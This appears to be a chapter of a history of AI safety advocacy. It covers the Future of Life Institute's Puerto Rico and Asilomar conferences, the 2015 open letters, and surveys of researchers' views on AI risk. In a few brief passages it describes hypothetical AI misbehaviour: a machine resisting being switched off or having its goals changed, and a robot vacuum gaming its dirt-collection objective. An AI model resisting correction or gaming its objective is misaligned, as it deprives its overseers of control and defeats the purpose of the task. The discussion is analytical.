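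They found three more founders in about two weeks. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had run another non-profit with Tegmark for a decade and agreed to join over dinner. Jaan Tallinn, already a donor to MIRI, agreed after an hour-long call to give up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, was to lead a team of young volunteers. Between these conversations, Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, just after Google had bought it, and left feeling that its plan to "solve intelligence" might succeed.

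About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area came to the first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March. They agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change all deserved attention, but that FLI's first big goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. The physicist Frank Wilczek suggested starting with a newspaper article, which became the warning he signed with Hawking, Russell and Tegmark. The New York Times and many other American papers rejected it. Tegmark then posted it on the Huffington Post, whose founder put it at the top of the front page. Tegmark credits this with setting off a wave of coverage that Musk and Gates joined. That probably overstates its effect, because Musk was already worried about AI.

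FLI launched publicly at MIT on 24 May, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists a panel covering synthetic biology, personal genetics, the economy, autonomous weapons and "singularity scenarios", which were Tallinn's subject. FLI treated superintelligence as one topic among several at the launch and at both conferences.

### From worrying to working

Tegmark writes that he wanted the Puerto Rico conference to move the discussion of AI safety "from worrying to working". People had been bickering about how worried to be, and he wanted them to agree on research projects that somebody could start right away. This was shrewd, because researchers may well agree on what would be useful even if they will probably never agree on how frightened to be. One who expects human-level AI in twenty years and one who expects it in two hundred could both want a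 way to check that a complicated program does what its makers intended.

Tegmark also thought that many AI researchers dismissed talk of risk as scaremongering by people who wanted to stop progress, and that many of those who did worry kept quiet because they feared looking like "alarmist technophobes". He wrote this in 2017, after the conference had succeeded, but it is much more direct evidence than anything from before 2014 that advocates were trying to get worried experts to speak openly as well as to persuade sceptics.

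Months before the conference, FLI's volunteers began collecting ideas for safety research from around the world and asking for comments on the growing list. Russell and three younger helpers, Daniel Dewey, János Krámar and Richard Mallah, then condensed the list into a document of research priorities for the participants to discuss. MIRI wrote a series of papers explaining the technical problems it worked on. Tegmark hoped that if people agreed there was useful work to do, some of them would start doing it, and that somebody might even fund it, since government agencies were giving the subject essentially nothing.

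### Getting researchers to come

Prominent researchers had little reason to attend a conference on a controversial subject run by people they did not know. To attract them, the founders held it at a beach resort in January and used Tallinn's funding to make it free. They gave it the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges".

Tegmark considered Russell's help the most important part of the plan, because Russell brought in other leaders of the field to organise the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven. It included DeepMind's three founders, Peter Norvig, director of research at Google, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The other six were professors, among them Francesca Rossi, who headed one of the field's main international conferences, and Bart Selman, who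 had led an earlier inquiry into AI's long-term future with Horvitz. Nobody on the committee came from MIRI or FHI, so AI researchers were invited by colleagues. Members did not have to be alarmed about AI to serve on the committee, and Horvitz was not alarmed.

Tegmark also phoned many researchers, hoping to sign up enough well-known ones to attract the rest. He used researchers' respect for the leaders of their field much as Bostrom's publicists used praise from Gates and Musk, but his audience could judge the technical claims for itself.

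The organisers kept journalists out, which made the invitation more attractive and spared participants the kind of headlines that had followed Musk's "demon" remark. Tegmark also imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. FLI published a stricter version, promising that nobody would share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. These rules let a professor admit to a worry or change her mind without the press reporting it, but they also made it hard for outsiders to check how much disagreement there had been. Some critics object to such closed meetings on principle.

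FLI names Tallinn, itself and CSER as the sources of money and organisational help, and lists no companies, so people who already believed in the danger paid for the researchers to come and discuss it.

### Three days in Puerto Rico

Guests arrived on Friday 2 January 2015 for a reception and left after lunch on Monday 5 January. The published programme had five main sessions of three hours each.

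| When | Session | Speakers | Others on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Overview of the four themes | Ryan Calo (law), Erik Brynjolfsson (economics), Richard Sutton (human-level AI), Stuart Russell (the long-term future) | None listed |
| Saturday, from 4 p.m. | Optimizing the economic impact of AI | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson, Scott Phoenix |
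| Sunday morning | Creating human-level AI: how and when? | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah, Richard Sutton |
| Sunday, from 4 p.m. | Intelligence explosion: science or fiction? | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Monday morning | Law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck | Ryan Calo, Tom Dietterich, Kent Walker |

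The session on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly, took up only a fifth of this time and came after the sessions on economics and timelines. The effect of automation on jobs was hard to dismiss as science fiction, so it was an easy subject for people who had never met. On Sunday morning, the organisers asked everyone to discuss only whether human-level AI would arrive, when and by what route. They put off all questions about what would happen next, including whether machines would have goals, until four o'clock. By then the participants had spent the morning listening to Hassabis and other builders of AI treat human-level machines as an engineering problem, which made it easier to ask what such machines might do.

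FLI did not publish its reasons for this order. One may have been that it makes sense to discuss whether something can exist before discussing its consequences, but that does not explain why the conference ended with a morning on the law. The organisers introduced that session by saying that if driverless cars halved the 32,000 deaths on American roads each year, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks for the lives saved. The order put the most contentious session in the middle of the conference, and participants discussed liability just before going home.

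Each session had a few talks of about twenty minutes, followed by a panel and a general discussion. On Saturday and Sunday the organisers also left more than two hours after lunch for "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", after which small groups reported back. In an interview with Filan (2025) at a later workshop of the same kind, Aguirre said that the programme usually mattered less than "who you can corner in various breaks". Such conversations were particularly needed in early 2015, when, Aguirre recalled, FLI brought together academics, companies, non-profit groups and a few policy-makers who were not yet talking to each other.

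The organisers had planned a climax for Sunday evening. Tegmark, who was chairing the session on an intelligence explosion, had told the panellists to stay in their seats at the end without telling them why. He remarked that after so much talk of serious risks it would be nice to cheer everyone up before the banquet, and handed the microphone to Musk, who announced that he would give a large amount of money for AI safety research. Musk didn't say how much. SpaceX, his rocket company, was two days from an important launch and wanted no competing headlines, so Tegmark used the Chatham House Rule to ask the whole room to keep the news secret for nine days. An audience that had spent three hours on the most speculative subject of the weekend learned, before it had left the room, that there would be money to study it. (The sum was $10 million, most of which FLI later gave out as research grants.)

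### Who was in the room, and who was not

FLI's review of the year, *2015*, puts attendance at about 80 (Conn, 2015). This fits the group photograph, in which FLI identifies 79 people, including Aguirre, who took the picture and then added himself to it. The guests included Musk, the three DeepMind founders and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year. Google's chief lawyer and the president of the main American association for AI research also came. Many of the advocates attended, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Muehlhauser from MIRI, Bostrom and several of his Oxford colleagues, and Paul Christiano and Katja Grace.

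Yudkowsky sat on a panel with one of DeepMind's founders and professors from Cornell and Imperial College. This was probably the most valuable part of the conference for MIRI, which had long wanted to be in such company.

Not all the guests agreed with the advocates. Hanson, one of Bostrom's critics, spoke on the economics panel. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), gave what Tegmark calls a passionate defence of "digital utopianism", the view that digital minds are the natural next step in evolution and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people leave them free.

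But several of the most prominent sceptics do not appear in the photograph or the programme, including Oren Etzioni, Facebook's head of AI research Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, had compared the fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Brooks had told Tegmark a month earlier that he was 100% sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. It is unclear whether the four declined or FLI never invited them, but either way, any agreement in Puerto Rico was among people willing to spend a weekend on the subject.

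### What Soares found

In July 2015, Nate Soares, who was by then running MIRI, described the conference in a published letter to MIRI's supporters. He had arrived expecting to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He called the atmosphere electric and predicted that some people would come to see Puerto Rico as the birthplace of the field of AI alignment.

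Soares had good reasons to remember the conference warmly. FLI had granted MIRI $300,000, more than half of what MIRI spent in all of 2011. The priorities document cited MIRI's earlier work extensively, and he was about to ask his readers for money. Selman, who told Tegmark that he had "honestly never seen a better organized or more exciting" scientific meeting, had helped to organise it. But Russell and Selman both became official advisers to MIRI in the following months, which supports Soares, because two senior professors are unlikely to have lent their names to an institute that they thought was wasting its time.

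Soares's wording shows how limited the agreement was. He had prepared to defend a claim about superintelligence but found agreement that AI faced many challenges, which Horvitz could have accepted without changing his mind. Tegmark's "remarkable consensus" was that the field needed more safety research, and almost everyone signed an open letter saying so before leaving. Conn contrasts this with the time before the conference, when relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety. But this compares the whole field with a hand-picked group, and nobody had asked the guests for their opinions before they arrived. The Puerto Rico conference may have changed some minds. It more certainly let people who were already sympathetic find out how many of their colleagues were too, which had been half of Tegmark's purpose.

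### Asilomar, two years later

The second conference was about twice as large. In *Beneficial AI 2017*, Conn (2017) names 156 people and leaves one face unidentified. The list omits at least two speakers, Hassabis and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, so attendance was probably close to 160. The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, and Alexander Tamas. All seven members of the scientific committee had served on the first conference's committee, but DeepMind's founders were no longer members.

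FLI kept the order of sessions from Puerto Rico: economics on the first afternoon, human-level AI the next morning, superintelligence that afternoon and law on the last day. It relaxed the secrecy. Participants had a "FrieNDA", FLI's name for a friendly non-disclosure agreement, and FLI put most of the talks and panels online once the speakers approved.

More sceptics came this time, including Ng, LeCun and Etzioni, but none of them sat on the superintelligence panels. Ng spoke about automation, and LeCun and Etzioni about how to build human-level AI. Tegmark reports that all nine members of the main superintelligence panel, including Musk, Hassabis, Russell and Bostrom, thought that people would probably develop superintelligence and that safety research was important. Online viewers could see that the nine did agree, but FLI had chosen who was on the panel.

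FLI's grant recipients gave two days of talks before the main conference. The talks had so many slides of mathematics that Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked that FLI had clearly succeeded in creating a research field, because the meetings had become boring.

Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, had tried to decline his invitation because he knew nothing about programming. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, published on Slate Star Codex, he called the event partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". He thought FLI offered people free food and a few days of talks on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, and "sandwiched" an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle. In his view, this let anyone who felt embarrassed tell friends that they had come to discuss unemployment and had listened to Musk on superintelligence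 only because they were already there.

One of the best-received talks was about breaking the taboo on AI safety. The speaker described a young researcher who hid his work on the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor had been secretly studying it too. At Asilomar, both would have seen prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and a room full of colleagues applaud.

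Alexander thought the conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, though he joked that it did so "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Applause shows each listener that the subject is now respectable, and respectable subjects attract students and grants even if the people clapping weren't convinced. The weakness of this method is that the applause is poor evidence of what they believed.

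Research had also advanced since the Puerto Rico conference. Alexander heard much about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal and trains the behaviour. A related proposal was to build an AI designed to allow for its imperfect understanding of what people want. Unlike the machines in Bostrom's book, such an AI might not resist being switched off, since the person doing so may well have information about human wishes that it lacks. The technical people Alexander met thought this was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from scratch. If they were right, this illustrates why advocates wanted the work to start early.

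Some participants also discussed the danger of a race in which rival teams skip their safety tests. Alexander reported that the guests, mostly Americans and Europeans, realised they had no comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. He asked readers who had such contacts to write to him. FLI had filled the conference through personal connections, which did not extend to two of the countries that mattered most in an arms race.

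### The twenty-three principles

FLI used the Asilomar conference to find out what such a mixed group could agree on. Before it began, Lucas Perry of FLI read the recent reports on AI by the US government, Stanford University, industry and others, and extracted their recommendations. His colleagues merged similar ones and sent the list to the participants for comment. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording at lunch. FLI then surveyed all the participants on every version of each principle. It kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported, according to Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Aguirre, whom Gizmodo quoted, wanted many kinds of people involved but also wanted the result to rest on the knowledge of those who build the systems.

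Five of the twenty-three surviving principles are about research. They call for beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence, funding for safety, contact with policy-makers, trust between researchers, and cooperation between rival teams to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen are about ethics. Under these, builders should make their systems safe, make it possible to find out why one caused harm, and align highly autonomous systems with human values. People should control their own data and choose whether to delegate decisions to machines, everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates, and nations should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

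The last five principles deal with the long term. Because there is no consensus on the upper limits of AI, people should avoid strong assumptions about them. They should plan for advanced AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth", work to reduce catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and strictly control any system that improves or copies itself. They should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom had proposed this last principle in almost the same words in 2014.

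Alexander considered most of these "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch geniuses debate them. At some tables people rolled their eyes, while at others, his girlfriend told him, they "did everything short of come to blows".

Tegmark answers that many of the principles "have real teeth", and that this is easiest to see by denying them. Anyone who says that superintelligence is impossible contradicts the principle about upper limits, and anyone who calls research on existential risk a total waste contradicts the one about risks. He is right about the first, but the principle about risks requires only effort in proportion to expected impact, so someone who expects almost no impact could sign it and do almost nothing. The 90% rule favoured wording of this kind. It also removed a principle that Tegmark liked, a warning against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would be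 conscious, which reached only 88%.

Two signatories of the principle about upper limits read it very differently, though any tally of support counts them equally. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told FLI that as a scientist he naturally agreed with it, but that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville compared AI safety to cryptography, in which people prepare for the worst case, and concluded that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible.

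Still, the principles went much further than anything the guests in Puerto Rico had signed. Tegmark points out that the most frightening word in the 2015 letter was "pitfalls", and he is sure that the earlier group would never have adopted a text about existential risk and self-improving machines. In Puerto Rico he had regarded most AI researchers with "respect and fear", as people he had to persuade, but during a discussion of law at Asilomar he felt that everyone in the auditorium was on the same team.

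Larry Page of Google, Hassabis of DeepMind, and Altman and Sutskever of OpenAI all came to the conference that asked rival developers to cooperate on safety, but FLI had no way to hold them to it. Eight years later, Aguirre told Filan that in those days one could get the heads of the labs in one room and have them "smiling and agreeing with each other". By 2025, he said, they were bitter rivals, and some were more or less enemies.

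## What did signatures show about what AI researchers believed?

Almost everyone at the Puerto Rico conference signed an open letter before leaving, and FLI published it on 11 January 2015. The signatories included several of the best-known researchers in AI, as well as Musk and Hawking. The letter was much milder than Bostrom's warnings about superintelligent machines, though a newspaper reader could easily have concluded from the names that the field now shared his fear. In a survey the following year, most researchers accepted that advanced AI posed a real problem, but few thought it more worth working on than other problems in the field.

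### A letter that doubters could sign

Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long. The signatories observe that AI has had remarkable successes in tasks such as recognising speech, and that even small improvements are now worth large sums, which attracts more investment. They consider an end to disease and poverty conceivable. They recommend research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

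The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or even human-level AI, and it does not predict when anything will happen. The signatories did not ask governments to regulate AI or companies to slow down, and they did not promise to do any of the research themselves.

The details were in an attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). About half of it covered problems that already existed or soon would, such as which jobs AI would automate and whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. It listed four kinds of work for computer scientists: proving that a system meets its specification (verification), making sure that a system that does so does nothing unwanted (validity), keeping outsiders from tampering with it (security), and letting people correct it once it is running (control).

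A proof about a program has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the program can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. The paper takes its example of a wrong requirement from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump its dirt on the floor, clean it up and dump it again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Bostrom's paperclip factory has the same fault, but readers can see it in the vacuum cleaner without believing in superintelligence.

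The long-term half of the document has the same four headings as the short-term half, so a specialist in checking software could read it as an extension of familiar work. For example, if a program can rewrite itself, its makers would like a proof that each new version is as safe as the last. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious method, because a powerful formal system cannot simply be used to prove that an equally powerful one is reliable. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people try to switch them off or change their goals.

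They justified this half by comparing it to home insurance. A family insures its house because the chance of a fire, even if low, is more than negligible, and they argued that a modest investment in safety research makes sense for the same reason. But they applied this reasoning to the probability that somebody would build machines able to surpass people at most mental tasks, and gave no probability that such machines would cause a catastrophe. A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and another who put it at one in two could both accept the comparison, since they did not specify how large a "modest" investment is.

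The research agenda discusses superintelligence directly only at the very end. Even there, it quotes a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008 and 2009, whose members felt "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research on complex systems.

This explains how Oren Etzioni could sign. In December 2014 he had published an essay arguing that AI would empower people rather than exterminate them, but he had long cared about safe software. According to *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* (2014), a LessWrong post about the essay, he co-wrote one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety in 1994. The priorities document quotes that paper's warning that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Yann LeCun of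 Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, also signed. FLI's selection of prominent signatories does not include Andrew Ng or Rodney Brooks.

A signature revealed little about a researcher's views on existential risk, as Tom Dietterich's case shows. Dietterich, then AAAI's president, spoke on a panel in Puerto Rico and signed the letter. Years later, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read a survey of AI researchers and declined to take part because he thought many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective.

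The number of signatures is even weaker evidence of what AI researchers believed, because most of the people who signed were not AI researchers. On the day of publication, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories, all of whom it described as AI scientists or safety researchers. FLI then let the public sign online, and its page gives the total as more than 8,000 in one place and 11,251 in another.

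### What the headlines made of it

Journalists had to turn a bland recommendation into news. CIO's headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, was close to the text, although its sub-heading mentioned AI "developing beyond human control". The BBC chose *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, but the letter contained no pledge and the signatories wanted more research. In CNET's headline, experts signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines". Galef (2015), writing for FLI in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed thirteen outlets as sample coverage, including these three. Galef's announcement also strengthened the letter's wording slightly, referring to "rapid progress in AI" where the letter said only that research was "progressing steadily".

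Anyone who learned of the letter from headlines would have thought its signatories were much more frightened than they had said. Some AI researchers evidently formed a similar impression. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark published a later version of their document as an article, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they added that people had called the agenda "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously contest" the description.

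### The letter on autonomous weapons

FLI published another letter on 28 July 2015, at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. People often confuse it with the earlier one. It concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years rather than decades. They feared that an arms race between the major powers would make the weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and that terrorists and dictators would get them. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

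More than 1,000 people had signed the July letter by the time it appeared, and eventually about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers and 26,000 others did. These signatures are better evidence of what AI researchers wanted than those on the January letter, because FLI counted the researchers separately and they had asked for something definite. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban, noted that the January document had included questions about autonomous weapons. One was whether a ban would be practical, and the July signatories said governments should adopt one.

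But signatures on the July letter don't show what researchers believed about superintelligence. LeCun signed it even though he thought fears of a machine takeover were misguided. A drone can kill the wrong person without having any abilities beyond those its makers intended, and the letter mainly warned about people using the weapons as designed. The signatories also had a professional motive, since they warned that a public backlash against AI weapons could curtail the field's future benefits.

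### How a letter can work without persuading anyone

A letter can change what people do even if their beliefs stay the same. Researchers who worry in private can see from the list of signatories that others worry too.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on such observations. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but signing a letter works the same way. If 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the researcher with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the researcher with threshold 1 to sign, which is enough for the researcher with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

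If the researcher who needed to see one signature needs to see two instead, the letter ends with one signatory. The researcher with threshold 0 still signs, but nobody else will sign after seeing only one name. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and a survey of private opinion could not distinguish this group from the original. But an observer would describe the original group as united and this one as indifferent, apart from a single eccentric.

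A prominent outsider could restart the stalled group. If a famous physicist adds his name, there are two signatures, and the two people waiting for a second name both sign. With four signatures, the researchers with thresholds of 3 and 4 sign too, and eventually everybody does. FLI avoided the problem even more simply by gathering its first signatures at a private conference and publishing more than 70 names at once, so nobody had to go first in public.

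The model illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence that it operated here. Nobody measured researchers' thresholds, and the simple version of the model treats all signatures alike, though a well-known professor's surely counts for more than a stranger's. Signatures would have grown from 70 to thousands in much the same way if people had read about the letter, agreed with it and signed without caring who else had. The model does explain why Alexander could suspect, at Asilomar, that FLI was creating the appearance of agreement whether or not the agreement existed.

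### The researchers who objected

Some researchers said openly that the fear was mistaken, though their reasons differed. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay of November 2014, Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people had seen real advances in one part of the field and overlooked how much harder it would be to build a machine with intentions of its own. Ng, who had joked about overpopulation on Mars, also considered the danger remote, and wanted people to pay attention to lost jobs instead. LeCun doubted that progress would keep accelerating. He told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2015 that the first part of an S-curve looks a lot like an exponential, so growth that seems explosive may soon hit a limit.

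If these forecasts were right, they weakened the case for urgency but did not remove it, because the advocates had never relied on AI arriving soon. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but thought the safety research would take decades. Brooks could answer, without contradicting himself, that people could still wait because they had a few hundred years.

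Etzioni and LeCun also objected to the argument itself. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reprinted a passage in which Etzioni wrote that the frightening picture of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". A calculator that becomes much better at arithmetic does not start to want things. LeCun added that people's drives for power and self-preservation come from evolution, and that machines would lack them unless somebody built them in. This is a good reply to the *Terminator* films but not to Bostrom, whose paperclip factory needs no will of its own. The objection works better as an engineering claim that people can build very capable systems that answer questions and stop. Karnofsky had proposed something similar in 2012, and neither side could test it at the time.

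Marginal Revolution published its collection of sceptics because Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, which was a fair complaint about the coverage. Alexander replied the same month with a list of AI researchers who did take the risk seriously. He joked that sceptics and believers differed only in emphasis, since both wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem and neither wanted panic. That was roughly true of those who had signed the January letter, but less true of Brooks, or of Musk, who had called for regulation.

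Others feared that alarm would damage the field. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, after an online vote. It named Musk and Hawking as examples. The award was unfair, since the letter both men had signed recommended research, but Musk had made the accusation easy by talking of summoning a demon.

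### Asking researchers directly

Only people who agree with a letter sign it, so a survey is better evidence of opinion, as long as sceptics answer it too. The most quoted survey of the period began before the campaign. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked when it would exist and how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be.

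| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

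Müller and Bostrom summarized the results as a chance of about one in three that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. But 42% of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and they were the most worried. The two mainly technical groups put the chance at about one in five, which is still high for researchers assessing their own field.

It is hard to know what the people who did not reply thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that others had felt the same, so they pressed 28 non-respondents and received three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected AI later than those who had replied, but three answers are too few to show much. The invitation to the most-cited authors had also given the title of Bostrom's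 forthcoming book, which may have put sceptics off.

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with his own survey in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent one question to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers chosen for sustained contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied (41%), none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

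Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future, and so had counted Russell, who had ticked "more than 25 years", among the unworried. They wrote that the same reasoning would let people ignore climate change. They added that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

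They were plainly right about what the poll meant, but their own evidence was weaker than it sounded. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 had answered, so "more than half" could have meant as few as 15 people. Etzioni conceded little on the substance in his reply, but he apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

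### The 2016 survey

A much better survey was already under way. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in May and June 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, which made it harder for people to take part or refuse because of their views on risk. But the researchers were not neutral. Katja Grace had signed the January letter, Dafoe was a co-author, and FLI helped fund the survey.

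The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would have an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance that the effect would be extremely good. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

The most revealing questions in Grace and colleagues' survey were about Russell's argument that a highly capable machine may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Seventy per cent of respondents thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% put it among the most important in the field. Asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, 63% said less valuable than working on other problems, and about 8% said more. Just under half wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one.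 A researcher with these typical opinions could happily have signed the January letter and continued to work on other problems.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Researchers who did not reply had on average about 65% more citations than those who did, so the survey somewhat under-represented the most established researchers. Small changes in wording also shifted the forecasts by decades. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but when Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about automating all occupations, which is nearly the same thing, the answer was 122 years. People whose forecasts depend this much on wording probably have no settled view on whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 1%.

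### Later surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated most of the questions in 2022 and 2023.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
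| Want a higher priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The response rate in 2023 was 15%. Dietterich was among those who declined, and if many others declined for his reason, the results would exaggerate concern. Grace, who led all these surveys, answers this fairly convincingly in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines, the median chance of extinction or something similar was also 5%, so people already worried about AI cannot have produced the figure. This does not answer Dietterich's complaint that the questions suggest a danger, because such wording would influence indifferent respondents too.

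Researchers may also disagree because many of them have not studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the main concepts of AI safety. That makes their opinions weaker evidence about the risk, whichever side they take.

The latest survey results suggest that AI researchers have become more concerned. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower one. Some of the difference may come from the wording, but the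 January 2015 letter did not raise the possibility of slowing down at all.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. These experts therefore thought the danger depended strongly on the speed of progress. The panel included several kinds of experts, so its figures are not comparable with those from surveys of published AI researchers.

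### Famous endorsers or better machines?

Researchers' support for safety research rose most when their forecasts for powerful AI barely changed, which suggests that they had not grown more concerned mainly because it seemed closer. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose by nineteen percentage points, while the expected date moved by one year. Between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the share rose by only two points, while the expected date became thirteen years earlier.

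Something other than shorter forecasts must therefore explain most of the rise. Prominent endorsers may have helped by making the subject respectable, as FLI had intended. But between 2016 and 2022 researchers also saw AI systems make biased decisions and fail in unexpected ways, and many young people entered the field, so the later respondents were largely different people. No survey asked the same questions of a similar group before 2014, so the effect of Bostrom's book and the first endorsements cannot be measured. The median estimate of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout, so if the endorsers changed anything, they probably changed what researchers thought worth funding rather than how dangerous they thought AI was.

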